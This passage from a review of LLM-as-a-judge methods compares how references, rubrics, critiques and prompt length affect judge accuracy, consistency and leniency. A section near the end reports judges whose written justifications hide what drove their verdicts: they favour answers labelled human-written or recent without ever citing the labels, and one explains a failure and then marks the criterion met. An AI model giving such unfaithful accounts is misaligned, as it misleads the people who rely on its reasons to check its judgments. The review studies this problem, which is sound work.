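A judge can also follow the reference too closely. Besides RefEval, Shi and colleagues tested RefMatch, a prompt that asks which answer is more similar to the reference in meaning and style. The 11 weaker judges reached 77.7% accuracy with RefMatch, almost as high as with RefEval. But when GPT-4o used RefMatch with its own references, its accuracy fell to 84.6%, from 86.8% with no reference. The loss was 4.0 points on HREF and 2.8 on MT-Bench. A likely reason is that GPT-4o could already recognise many good answers, and the instruction to look for similarity made it reject some that differed from its reference.

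Judges can also demand too much detail. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark of questions about statutes, compared a judge with two of the researchers, who had the official answers and the relevant legal documents. The researchers accepted 72.0% of GPT-4o's answers. The judge rejected 15% of the answers they had accepted, but passed only about 3% of those they had rejected. The wrongly rejected answers typically fitted the facts but left something unspecified. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a reference, so the judge might have been just as strict without one.

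*Climate Finance Bench* (2025) gave its judges the correct answer, but they still had trouble separating complete answers from incomplete ones. An annotator had labelled 330 answers as correct, incomplete or incorrect. The judges agreed with the annotator in 82–84% of cases when both "correct" and "incomplete" counted as a match. When only "correct" counted, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed in 69% and Llama 3.1 8B in 54%, or 50% when the prompt left out the question. A reference alone doesn't show which of its details an answer can leave out, while the question gives at least some indication. Zhang's disagreement with the ASQA labels was also about which details an answer can leave out.

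### One right answer or many

How the prompt should treat a reference depends on how many different answers would be acceptable.

| Task | What can differ from the reference? | What the prompt should say |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, a number | Almost nothing | Follow the reference, even if you believe it is wrong |
| An algebraic expression, a name, a short fact | The form | Accept anything equivalent |
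| A factual question with a longer answer | Wording, order and amount of detail | Which points an answer must contain and which are optional |
| A summary, an essay, advice, a legal argument | Content as well as form | Treat the reference as one good example, and don't penalise sound alternatives |

There are often several correct ways to fix a sentence's grammar, even though the task seems to have one answer. Without more context, "She don't agree" can correctly become either "She doesn't agree" or "She didn't agree".

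Only parts of this advice have direct support. Lee and colleagues' experiment supports the instruction in the first row, though the instruction doesn't fully solve the problem. For longer factual answers, Zhang's results favour splitting the reference into claims, provided the evaluator has decided which claims are necessary. There is less evidence for tasks with many good answers. RefEval discourages content that goes beyond the reference. It worked on pairs where people mostly preferred the answer that kept to the instruction, but the same rule could penalise a useful addition in an essay.

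Shi and colleagues also had two small models judge their own answers, with and without references, and trained each model on its own verdicts. The models trained with references scored 2.3 to 5.6 points higher on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. Both improved substantially on coding and mathematics, but only one improved considerably on creative tasks, possibly because a single reference is less informative about what makes a creative answer good.

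Using several references improved accuracy only slightly at best, although it gives an unusual answer more chances to match one. Averaged over four collections, RefMatch had an accuracy of 77.0% with one reference and 74.8% when the judge saw three at once and had to find the closest match to any of them. Judging the pair separately with different references and taking a majority vote gave 77.9%. With RefEval, a vote over five references was 0.9 points more accurate than using one, but required five times as many judge calls.

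*GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public law examinations, instructs its judges in the prompt to credit legally sound departures from the reference solution. Three judges see the case, the reference solution and a model's essay. They compare the essay with the solution section by section and score how closely its results, reasoning and citations match. The final score is the median of the three. Crediting departures is fairer to a good essay that takes another route, but recognising one requires legal knowledge that the reference can't supply. Mao and colleagues found a similar problem in mathematics with RealMath-Eval, where every judge had a reference solution but the judges still misjudged students' unusual work.

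GPBam also checks whether its judges use the reference properly. For each case, the judges grade the reference solution, the reference solution to a different case, and an answer that only repeats the facts. The first should score near the top and the other two near the bottom. A high score for the solution to a different case would mean the judge was rewarding text that sounds like a good legal essay, whatever case it was about.

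## Does writing a critique before the verdict make it more accurate?

Unlike a rubric or a reference answer, a critique gives the judge no new information. It can help by making the judge check details it would otherwise skim, but a mistake in the critique can lead to a wrong verdict. Experiments have found gains and losses in accuracy, depending on the judge, on whether it scores or compares answers, and on how researchers extract the score.

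### What the order changes

A critique can inform the verdict only if it comes first, because a language model writes its output in order and a critique written afterward can only justify the verdict already given.

Whether a judge writes its reasons before or after the score can change the score substantially. In *LLM as a Scorer* (2024), an early version of GPT-4 scored 25 sets of dialogues that contained faults such as repetition. Its average score was 5.34 when it wrote its reasons first and 3.26 when it gave the score first, although the reasons were similar. These averages don't show which order was more accurate.

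Asking for a critique can also affect a verdict given before it, because the request is already in the judge's prompt. Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, suggest that a judge told to explain its rating chooses one that is easy to explain, and that such ratings tend to be closer to human ratings.

### Four kinds of "chain of thought"

Researchers use the term "chain of thought" for at least four procedures:

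- The judge solves the task itself before grading. The prompt for the Arena-Hard benchmark asks for this, and it reduced GPT-4's failures in Zheng and colleagues' mathematics test.
- The judge assesses the answer, naming its strengths and faults. This is what "critique" means here.
- The judge follows a list of evaluation steps. In G-Eval, a method from 2023, a language model writes the steps from the task description and the criteria. The judge then receives them in its prompt and returns only a score.
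- A reasoning model, such as DeepSeek-R1, works through the problem at length before it gives its reply. The user may see little or none of this reasoning.

Evidence for one procedure doesn't apply to the others. G-Eval's steps, for example, don't refer to the particular answer being graded, and Chiang and Lee found that they often just paraphrase the criteria. Adding the steps brought ChatGPT's ratings of news summaries closer to people's on three criteria and further away on the fourth. On chatbot replies, the steps made no significant difference on three criteria and lowered the correlation with people's ratings on the fourth.

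When the judge is a reasoning model, asking for the verdict alone removes the critique from the visible answer, but the model still reasons before it gives the verdict.

### Early results favoured critiques

According to the survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024), explanations help users understand an evaluation and bring it closer to human judgment. Chiang and Lee (2023) found support for the second claim. They asked ChatGPT to rate summaries and chatbot replies on four criteria each, changed only how the prompt asked for the rating, and averaged 20 runs. The table gives the average Pearson correlation with human ratings.

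| What the prompt asked for | Summaries | Chatbot replies |
|---|---|---|
| A score only | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| A rating, in any form | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| A rating, then an explanation | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| An analysis, then a rating | 0.52 | 0.60 |

Chiang and Lee got the highest averages when the model analysed before scoring, but found no significant advantage over explaining afterwards. About half of the improvement came from letting ChatGPT answer in any form, even though it still mostly replied with a single number, without a critique. The study covers only one model, now long out of date, so its advice to always ask for an explanation needs newer evidence.

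### Removing the explanation

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test with more recent judges in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* They collected 650 questions with six answers each, and 13 judges compared every pair of answers in both orders. In the easy set, the six answers came from models of very different ability. In the hard set, all six came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they were much closer in quality.

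The study measures consistency, not agreement with experts. Its main measure, instability, is the share of pairs for which the judge's verdict on which answer is better changes when the two answers swap places. Six answers make 15 pairs, so if three pairs are judged inconsistently, instability is 0.20. A second measure counts how many verdicts would have to change for the answers to form a consistent ranking. This detects cycles, where a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

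In the standard prompt, Feng and colleagues asked each judge for an explanation and then a verdict. They repeated the test with a prompt for the verdict alone. The table shows instability (lower is better) for six of the judges and the average for all 13.

| Judge | Easy, explained | Easy, verdict only | Hard, explained | Hard, verdict only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.072 | 0.082 | 0.250 | 0.244 |
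| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.115 | 0.142 | 0.396 | 0.413 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.157 | 0.129 | 0.467 | 0.349 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.164 | 0.152 | 0.502 | 0.417 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.162 | 0.180 | 0.413 | 0.649 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.221 | 0.364 | 0.573 | 0.625 |
| Average of 13 | 0.147 | 0.166 | 0.413 | 0.436 |

On the easy set, 10 of the 13 judges became less consistent without the explanation. On the hard set, seven became less consistent and six became more consistent, though three of those six changed by less than 0.01.

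Feng and colleagues conclude that weaker judges need to write an explanation on hard cases, while some of the best do as well or better without one. Qwen3 30B and DeepSeek-V3 fit this pattern, but GPT-4o mini, one of the least consistent judges on the hard set, improved considerably when it stopped explaining. GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 improved on both sets without explanations, so the effect may depend more on the particular model than on its strength.

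Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 are reasoning models, so the test probably removed only their visible explanations. That might be why their results on the hard set barely changed. Feng and colleagues also found that gpt-oss-120b judged more consistently at higher reasoning settings.

A consistent judge can still be wrong. For example, a judge that called every pair a tie would score a perfect zero on both measures. Feng and colleagues found that the less consistent of their 13 judges also made more errors on two sets with known answers, with correlations of about 0.8 to 0.9. But that comparison is between different models, so it doesn't show that a prompt that makes one model more consistent also makes it more accurate.

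Part of the inconsistency may come from the critiques, because a judge that writes a new one for every pair can apply a different standard each time. When the judge wrote one rubric per question and used it for all pairs, instability fell by 16.1%.

### What one critique hides about the score

Critiques can also lower accuracy by hiding how unsure the judge is. Before a language model writes a score, it assigns a probability to each possible one. Usually the evaluator sees only the most likely score, but the probabilities can also give a mean. Suppose a judge scores two answers from 1 to 5 (the figures are invented):

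| | Chance of a 3 | Chance of a 4 | Chance of a 5 | Most likely score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 10% | 50% | 40% | 4 | 4.3 |
| Answer B | 40% | 50% | 10% | 4 | 3.7 |

The most likely score is 4 for both A and B, so they tie on that measure. The mean is 0.1 × 3 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.4 × 5 = 4.3 for A and 3.7 for B, which shows that the judge leans towards A.

A critique written first tends to remove this information. If the judge writes that answer A is "good, with minor gaps", it may then put 97% of the probability on 4, and do the same for B. On another run, it might have written a more enthusiastic critique of A and given it a 5. Its overall distribution of scores combines all the critiques it could write:

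P(score) = Σ P(critique) × P(score | critique)

A single run shows only one term of this sum.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested four judges with and without a critique before the verdict. The test used 2,985 pairs of answers from RewardBench, where the better answer in each pair is known, and 1,132 MT-Bench pairs on which human voters were unanimous. Judges earned one point for a correct preference and half a point for a tie. On RewardBench, with scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's score distribution was 0.103 without a critique and 0.039 with one.

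The next table gives accuracy on RewardBench, first with a brief critique and then without. In the first two columns, the judge scored each answer separately from 1 to 9. In the last column, it chose between the two answers, and the researchers averaged its probabilities over both orders of the answers.

| Judge | Most likely score | Mean score | Choosing between two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% → 84.0% | 87.4% → 88.0% | 88.6% → 90.5% |
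| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6% → 72.2% | 72.7% → 79.3% | 74.2% → 68.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 60.4% → 62.7% | 63.8% → 72.1% | 63.9% → 59.1% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 64.3% → 66.0% | 64.6% → 75.2% | 69.7% → 48.8% |

For single-answer scoring, dropping the critique raised accuracy by 6.5 points on average when the researchers took the mean of the judge's score distribution, but by only 1.4 points when they took the most likely score. Most of the harm from critiques therefore affects only evaluators who can use the score probabilities, which not every model provider makes available. GPT-4o's scores changed very little with either method.

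When the judges chose between two answers, the three small models did better with a critique. Wang and colleagues suggest that comparing two texts at once is harder for a small model, so the reasoning helps more than the resulting loss of information hurts. GPT-4o did better without a critique on RewardBench but slightly worse on MT-Bench (85.9% without, 87.3% with).

They tested only one critique prompt for each format and one critique per judgment. Averaging the scores from many critiques should restore some of the lost spread, but it takes more compute. Chiang and Lee averaged 20 runs, which may partly explain why critiques looked better in their experiment.

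The four judges all date from 2024 or earlier. The more recent *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) also finds that scores computed from the whole distribution usually beat the single most likely score. That result is about how to read the score and doesn't settle whether to ask for a critique.

### Judges trained to write critiques

Developers also train models specifically to judge. Prometheus 2, the last judge in the table above, was trained on 100,000 examples of graded feedback and 200,000 ranked pairs of answers. Feng and colleagues compared it and five other trained judges with the general-purpose models each was built on.

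On the hard set, training as a judge made five of the six models more consistent. Instability fell from 0.765 to 0.592 for Prometheus 2, and from 0.815 to 0.528 for M-Prometheus 7B, a multilingual relative. The exception was JudgeLRM 3B, which was trained to reason about its judgments. Its instability rose from 0.687 to 0.757, although the 7B version improved. Feng and colleagues suspect that the smaller model picked up flaws in its training data. Even the most consistent of the six, with an instability of 0.440, was far less consistent than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had no special training as a judge.

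These comparisons measure the effect of all the training, which teaches a model what people prefer as well as how to write feedback. Wang and colleagues tested the effect of the critique alone. They found that Prometheus 2's mean scores were about ten points more accurate without a critique. But when the model chose between two answers, omitting the critique lowered its accuracy to 48.8% on RewardBench and from 75.4% to 33.4% on MT-Bench, well below the 50% that guessing would give.

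Llama 3.1 8B, a general-purpose model, lost only 3.5 points on MT-Bench in the same test. Prometheus 2 may have come to depend on writing feedback before stating a preference, so turning the feedback off to save money could make its comparisons unreliable.

### Verdict first, critique second

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three formats: critique then verdict, verdict then critique, and verdict alone. Two judges, Qwen2.5 3B and GPT-OSS-20B, graded two small models' answers to medical and scientific questions, giving eight combinations of judge, model and subject. As in HealthBench, every question had its own rubric, and the judge decided whether the answer met each criterion, one at a time.

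The correct labels came from a majority vote of three stronger models, GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, so accuracy here means agreement with those models, not with experts. Giving the verdict before the critique was the most accurate format in five of the eight settings. This is only weak evidence that the format is better, because if the three formats were equally good and the settings independent, a particular format would still have about a 9% chance of coming first in at least five settings.

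Compared with writing the critique first, giving the verdict first also made the judges more lenient. They recognised more of the cases that deserved credit but wrongly credited more of those that didn't. Whether this raises accuracy depends on how common each case is. Say 70 of 100 criteria deserve credit, and a judge gets 80% of both kinds right, for an accuracy of 80%. If it moves to 90% on the 70 and 65% on the other 30, its accuracy rises to 82.5%. With only 30 deserving credit, the same change would lower it to 72.5%. (These figures are invented too.)

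GPT-OSS-120B then checked whether each critique logically supported its verdict. Critiques did so more often when the verdict came first, in seven of the eight settings. Verdicts given before the critique were also the least sensitive to stricter or looser instructions, again in seven settings. Asking for the verdict alone gave the most repeatable results.

Zhang and colleagues also used the judges' verdicts to train the two small models. Verdict-then-critique gave the best average result, or tied for it, in 12 of 16 combinations of model, judge and test set. The advantage was clearest with Qwen2.5 3B as the judge. They say this may be because a weak judge writes inaccurate critiques, which then mislead its verdicts. When a 7B model was both judge and student, verdict-then-critique beat critique-then-verdict by at most 0.009 on three of four test sets and lost by 0.035 on the fourth.

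These results are a reason to test both orders when using a small judge. They are weak evidence about the strongest current models, since neither judge was among them. GPT-OSS-20B is also a reasoning model, and if it reasoned before replying, its verdicts followed that reasoning even when they came before the written critique.

### Can a critique be trusted to explain the verdict?

A critique may support its verdict without explaining what caused it. When the critique comes second, the judge generates it with the verdict already in context, so one would expect the two to be more consistent even if something else caused the verdict.

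*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) calls an explanation faithful if it reflects the features of the texts that determined the verdict. When a judge systematically gives plausible explanations that cite other features, the paper calls this "rationalization bias". Researchers can't directly observe what determined a verdict, but they can keep the answers the same, change something irrelevant such as a label, and see whether the verdict changes and whether the explanation mentions the label.

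*The Silent Judge* (2025) reports that judges favoured answers labelled as new (2025) over answers labelled as old (1950), and answers labelled as human-written over answers labelled as coming from a language model. No justification, from any judge on any dataset, gave the label as a reason, so a person who read only the justifications would have seen no sign that the labels mattered.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) uses the same kind of test, with an output format that puts the choice before the reason, so the written reason can't have caused the choice. Putting the critique first lets it shape the verdict but doesn't guarantee that it will. The judge may already favour one answer when it starts writing. It may also contradict its own critique. In Han and Kim's made-up HealthBench case, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that an answer failed a criterion, then marked the criterion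 as met.

A critique can also make a judge look more certain than it is. If a judge gives a 55% chance to a score of 4 and 45% to a 2, a critique written after the 4 will give reasons for the 4 and leave out the case for the 2. Wang and colleagues suggest having the judge write a separate explanation for each of several possible scores, though they didn't test this.

The claims in a critique can still be useful because a person can check them, such as a claim that an answer recommends a dangerous dose, whether or not they were the reason for the verdict. But if a critique never mentions length, style or authorship, that is no evidence that they didn't affect the verdict.

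## Which aid matters most when they are tested together?

The value of an aid depends on which other aids the judge has. If a rubric already awards points for naming the tilt of the Earth's axis, a reference answer that names it adds little. Testing one aid at a time can't reveal such overlaps. Four studies varied several aids, or several features of the prompt, on the same answers, and two of them seem to disagree about whether criteria or reference answers matter more.

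### Polished answers that ignore the instruction

The earliest of the four, *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023), used judges that are now long out of date. It introduced LLMBar, the collection that Furuhashi's and Shi's teams later used. LLMBar's main set has 419 pairs of answers, each with one that follows the instruction and one that doesn't.

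A hundred "natural" pairs come from existing collections of human preferences. The researchers discarded or edited any pair where the choice was a matter of taste. The other 319 pairs are adversarial. For most of these, the researchers took an instruction, found or generated a similar one, and used an answer to the second as the bad answer to the first. One instruction asks for the surface area of a cube with sides of length 4. The good answer is just "96", while the bad one explains the general formula in full sentences but never gives the number.

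The researchers had ChatGPT judge each adversarial candidate eight times, dropped those it mostly got right, and checked the rest by hand. In a sample of 80 pairs from the whole set, two team members who hadn't helped build it agreed on 75.

GPT-4 then judged every pair in both orders with different prompts. One prompt added general rules: give most weight to whether an answer carries out the instruction, mark down answers that contain more or less than the user asked for, and ignore the order of the answers. Other prompts kept these rules and also had GPT-4 write a short critique before the verdict, up to three questions about what a good answer should do, or its own answer to serve as a reference.

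| Prompt | Natural pairs | Adversarial pairs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 93.5% | 73.1% | 77.2% |
| Rules | 95.5% | 80.8% | 83.7% |
| Rules and critique | 94.5% | 76.6% | 80.2% |
| Rules and own criteria | 93.0% | 82.0% | 84.2% |
| Rules and own reference | 95.5% | 82.6% | 85.2% |
| Rules, own criteria and own reference | 96.0% | 82.8% | 85.4% |

The rules raised average accuracy by 6.5 points, and the aids GPT-4 wrote for itself added at most another 1.7. The rules state the standard the researchers used to label the pairs, so they may have helped for the same reason as the tutors' rubric in the essay test, by showing the judge what the human graders valued. Without the rules, a judge could reasonably prefer an explanation of the formula to a bare number.

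The reference seems to have helped slightly more than the criteria, but this depends on how the average is calculated. Zeng and colleagues gave equal weight to the natural pairs and to each of four adversarial subsets, although the subsets range from 46 to 134 pairs. If every pair counts equally, the criteria add 1.2 points over the rules alone, the reference adds 1.3, and the two together add 2.7.

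The critique lowered accuracy by 3.5 points. Zeng and colleagues observed that the written reasoning often leaned further towards the more polished answer.

Weaker judges did much worse. With the rules, criteria and reference, Google's PaLM 2 rose from 64.9% to 72.9%, but ChatGPT and Llama 2 70B stayed below 50%. ChatGPT was at a disadvantage because the researchers had kept the adversarial pairs that misled it.

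A reference can make a large difference when the judge has to check arithmetic. In a separate test, GPT-4 had to choose between two answers to a two-digit sum in base 9, in which 27 + 15 is 43 instead of 42. With the rules alone, it was right 21.3% of the time, and a critique raised this only to 22.2%. With its own criteria and its own answer as a reference, it was right 93.5% of the time. The researchers didn't test these two aids separately, but criteria don't supply the answer to a sum, so the reference probably accounts for most of the gain. GPT-4 could evidently solve these problems in a separate call, as it could in Zheng and colleagues' mathematics test. On sums in base 10, a critique raised accuracy from 63.9% to 84.3%.

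Later work on LLMBar used newer judges but tested the aids separately. References helped Shi and colleagues' weaker judges more on the adversarial pairs than they helped GPT-4 here, perhaps because a stronger model wrote the references for those judges, whereas GPT-4 wrote its own.

### Taking the BiGGen Bench prompt apart

The standard BiGGen Bench prompt combines scoring criteria, a reference answer and a critique. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, from NEC and the University of Tokyo, removed these parts in different combinations. GPT-4o scored every answer five times under each condition. The table shows how strongly its average scores correlated with human scores.

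| What GPT-4o received | With a critique | Score only | Effect of the critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria and reference | 0.666 | 0.664 | +0.002 |
| Criteria only | 0.638 | 0.641 | −0.003 |
| Reference only | 0.591 | 0.570 | +0.021 |
| Neither | 0.487 | 0.422 | +0.065 |

With no aid, the correlation is 0.422. Adding only a critique raises it by 0.065, only the reference by 0.148, and only the criteria by 0.219. The critique helps least, and it makes almost no difference once the judge has the criteria. A likely reason is that the criteria already specify what to look for in the answer. Without them, the judge has to work that out, and writing a critique gives it a chance to do so.

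The critique matters more when the judge scores each answer once than when five scores are averaged. In single runs where GPT-4o always chose the most likely next word, adding a critique raised the correlation from 0.378 to 0.466 when the judge had neither the criteria nor the reference, and from 0.507 to 0.571 when it had only the reference. The critique still made no real difference when the judge had the criteria. Averaging five scores therefore recovers part of the correlation lost without a critique. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that a single score doesn't show how the judge's probability is spread over the other possible scores.

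Averaging also helped when no aid was missing, raising the correlation from 0.635 to 0.666, about as much as adding the reference to the criteria did. The researchers recommend averaging several scores without critiques as an alternative that takes little compute, but only when the judge has good criteria.

The criteria and the reference contain much of the same information, because one describes a perfect answer and the other is an example of one. When GPT-4o writes a critique, adding a reference raises the correlation by 0.104 if the prompt has no criteria, but by only 0.028 if it already has them.

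Llama 3.1 70B, the other judge, depended more on the aids. With critiques used in every condition, its correlation was 0.641 with both criteria and a reference, 0.581 with criteria only, 0.555 with a reference only, and 0.346 with neither. Criteria helped it more than a reference did, but the difference was smaller than for GPT-4o.

The researchers also removed some of the score descriptions. Describing only scores 1 and 5 gave the highest correlation with human scores, though describing all five did almost as well. Rubric writers may therefore be able to skip the intermediate levels, which are often the hardest to word. A detailed description of a middle level can fail to fit the answers that deserve that score, as with the answer about chest pain that fell between levels 3 and 4. However, this result comes from one benchmark, and leaving a 3 undefined makes it harder to understand why an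 answer got that score.

These results need some caution because the researchers report no confidence intervals, so the smaller differences may be chance, and because both judges date from 2024. If the human graders scored with the same criteria and reference, part of the improvement would also come from giving the judge the graders' instructions, as in the essay test.

### Official answers to examination questions

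*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Jhen-Ke Lin, 2026), by contrast, found that criteria added nothing measurable once judges had an official answer.

The experiment used 24 open-ended questions from three Taiwanese national examinations. The questions called for short answers, essays and drawings, which the models described in words. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answered all the questions. The same six configurations then graded every answer three times. They also graded an empty sheet and a sheet of official answers, which were available for 16 of the questions. A stronger model had extracted the criteria, score levels and official answers from the examination boards' published documents.

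With all of this material, it hardly mattered which judge did the grading. Lin divided the variance in scores into three parts:

- 95.6% came from differences between answers.
- 0.2% came from some judges being stricter than others overall.
- 4.3% came from judges reacting differently to particular answers.

The first figure is inflated because the answers cover 24 questions of varying difficulty, so judges get credit for agreeing that most models did badly on a hard question. Still, six costlier configurations, using GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, gave nearly the same scores as the cheap ones. Lin also found no sign that judges favoured longer answers or answers from their own model family.

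To see which part of the material mattered, Lin had the six original judges regrade the same answers to 12 of the questions, once with only the official answers and once with neither official answers nor criteria.

| What the judges received | Intraclass correlation | Change in average score | Spread between models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria and official answer | 0.880 | – | 100% |
| Official answer only | 0.888 | +0.016 | 114% |
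| Neither | 0.628 | +0.074 | 68% |

(A score of 1 means full marks. The last column gives the median for the five questions on which the judges had clearly separated the answers, relative to the spread with both aids.)

Removing the criteria left agreement between judges unchanged. Removing the official answers as well made grading more generous and less reliable, as measured by intraclass correlation. This correlation can fall because judges disagree more or because they give every answer a similar score, and here the scores moved closer together.

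The mathematics question and one civics question kept their full spread, apparently because the judges could work out the answers themselves. But on questions that the judges could check only against the official answer, the spread fell to 30–36% of its original size. Reasoning effort also began to matter. With neither aid, GPT-5.6 Luna's scores differed from the judges' earlier consensus by an average of 0.143 at low effort and 0.114 at high effort.

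### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Lin concludes that the official answer does nearly all the work. The experiment can't establish this, because it never took away the official answers while leaving the criteria in place. The order in which a researcher removes two overlapping aids affects which one looks more important, as GPT-4o's results on BiGGen Bench show:

| Removed first | Loss of correlation | Removed second | Further loss |
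|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | 0.075 | Reference | 0.104 |
| Reference | 0.028 | Criteria | 0.151 |

When aids are removed one after another, the one removed second appears to matter more, because nothing is left to make up for its absence. Lin removed the criteria first and concluded that the reference matters more. If BiGGen Bench had tested only that order, it could have reached the same conclusion. Judges might have graded the examinations just as well with criteria alone, especially if the criteria spelled out the correct points.

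The order doesn't explain everything, though. Removing only the criteria caused a drop of 0.075 on BiGGen Bench but no measurable drop on the examinations. One likely reason is that most of the examination questions have a settled answer, which contains nearly everything a judge needs, while BiGGen Bench includes many tasks with several good answers. For those tasks, a reference is only one example, and the criteria specify which differences from it matter.

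The examination essays do not test this explanation, because the boards publish no official answers for them. Three of the 12 questions were essays, and on those the judges in the "official answer only" condition had neither aid. The comparison between criteria and official answers therefore rests on the other nine questions. The judges also scored the six models' essays almost equally in all three conditions, and without human marks we cannot tell whether the essays were equally good.

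The two studies also measured different kinds of agreement. The BiGGen Bench figures measure judges' agreement with people, while Lin's measure agreement between judges, with no human examiner marking the answers. Mukherjee and colleagues found that judges can agree with each other about as much as people do, yet agree much less with people. Removing the criteria could have moved all six judges away from a human examiner's standard in the same direction without lowering the intraclass correlation.

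Similarly, on BiGGen Bench, removing the criteria lowered GPT-4o's correlation with human scores from 0.666 to 0.591. Its agreement with itself over five runs barely changed (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.908 before and 0.909 after), so repeating the grading would not have revealed the loss.

Lin checked the judges by having them grade the official answers, which received 99% of full marks on average. This is a weak check when the judge's prompt contains the same text. The official answers still scored 95.7% when the judges had neither aid, which is better evidence that the judges knew the material, but it doesn't show whether they deduct the right number of points from a flawed answer.

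With only 12 questions, Lin's experiment could also have missed a moderate benefit from criteria. Even on all 24 questions, the 95% confidence interval for the intraclass correlation ran from 0.815 to 0.966.

The two studies together suggest that a reference matters most when a question has one correct answer that the judge may not be able to produce, and that criteria matter most when many answers could be good and the judge can't infer what the graders value. The evidence for criteria on open-ended tasks is stronger because it includes human scores and every combination of criteria and references. A critique matters least of the three. On BiGGen Bench, it made almost no difference once the judge had criteria, and when the judge had neither criteria nor a reference, adding a critique helped less than adding either one.

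Lin's broader claim that grading needs little intelligence is also hard to extend to people's work, because all the answers came from language models. In RealMath-Eval, judges with a rubric and a reference solution still gave most student answers a different mark than the expert did.

### Strictness when every judge has the correct answer

Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested whether the rest of the prompt matters when a judge already has the correct answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 600 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions on many subjects. Ten reasoning models, given each question and its verified answer, then judged Gemini's response correct or incorrect. Each judge used low and medium reasoning effort and three prompts, which makes 60 combinations.

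The minimal prompt gave little more than the task. The short one added instructions and four examples. The long one added principles for grading, a step-by-step procedure and 14 examples.

The judges were right 96.5% of the time on average, and 96.4% of the time with lower reasoning effort. All of them still reasoned at the lower effort, so the test doesn't show how accurate they would be without any reasoning.

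The prompts also had similar accuracy but led to different kinds of error. Vaugrante and Hagendorff define leniency as the share of a judge's errors that consist of passing a wrong answer. It fell from 81.3% with the minimal prompt to 52.4% with the long one. Converting these shares into numbers of errors shows what changed:

| Prompt | Accuracy | Wrong answers passed | Correct answers failed |
|---|---|---|---|
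| Minimal | 96.6% | 330 | 76 |
| Short | 96.8% | 283 | 103 |
| Long | 96.0% | 249 | 226 |

(Each row covers 12,000 verdicts.)

With the long prompt, judges passed 81 fewer wrong answers but failed 150 more correct ones. Some judges failed more correct answers without passing fewer wrong ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, failed 4 correct answers with the minimal prompt and 54 with the long one, while the number of wrong answers it passed rose from 19 to 22.

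The long prompt's instructions, rather than its length, may explain this effect. They tell the judge to check the reasoning as well as the final answer, and to fail a response for a single critical error. A response that reaches the right answer by a faulty argument should therefore fail under the long prompt, but a judge with the minimal prompt could reasonably pass it. In some of the 226 "errors", the judge may have been following its instructions.

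The choice of model had an even larger effect on leniency. Gemini 3.7 Flash was right 94.1% of the time and GPT-5.6 Terra 95.6%, but wrong passes made up 97% of Gemini's errors and only 41% of GPT's. Gemini was grading answers from a model by the same company, which might explain some of its leniency. The experiment used answers from only one model, so it can't show whether Gemini would have been equally lenient with others.

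Such differences matter even when accuracy is the same. In a comparison between models, wrong passes help the weaker model more. Suppose a judge passes 5% of wrong answers and never fails a correct one. A model that gets half its answers wrong gains 2.5 points, and a model that gets a tenth wrong gains 0.5, so a gap of 40 points shrinks to 38. (The figures are invented.)

The 96.5% accuracy partly measures agreement between the judges. Vaugrante and Hagendorff took a verdict as the truth when at least 90% of the 60 combinations gave it. This rule settled 553 of the 600 items, but it would count a mistake as correct if nearly all the judges made it. People decided the other 47 items, on which the judges were right only 64.4% of the time and made 79% of all their recorded errors.

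Two other tests in the same study compare judges with independent human ratings. The ten models rated about 500 sentences for sentiment and about 500 others for toxicity, without a reference. Here the long prompt described each score on the scale and gave examples that people had rated. On a scale from 1 to 7, the judges' average error on toxicity fell from 0.68 points with the minimal prompt to 0.50 with the long one, but on sentiment only from 0.39 to 0.36. People also disagreed more about toxicity, so a description of the standard gave the judge more information. But the long prompt changed several things at once, so the experiment doesn't show whether the descriptions or the examples helped more.

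## Do these aids stop judges rewarding length, style and position?

A judge can agree well with people on average and still favour an answer for its length, formatting or place in the prompt. Rubrics and critiques have not eliminated these biases, though in principle they and reference answers should all help by directing the judge to the content. Critiques made some judges less partial to formatted text but more partial to long answers, and judges with a rubric still marked down essays in informal English.

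### Changing one feature at a time

To measure a surface bias, researchers change only the irrelevant feature and see whether the verdict moves. They might pad an answer with sentences that add nothing, or turn plain prose into a bulleted list, and then show the judge both versions. An unbiased judge should call the pair a tie. A simple bias score is

bias = share of pairs where the judge prefers the version with the feature − share where it prefers the other version

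If a judge prefers the padded answer in 30 of 50 pairs and the original in 10, and calls the other 10 ties, its score is 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40.

A judge that called every pair a tie would also score zero, so *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds a second requirement. The verdict must change when a small edit alters the substance, as well as stay the same when an edit leaves the substance alone.

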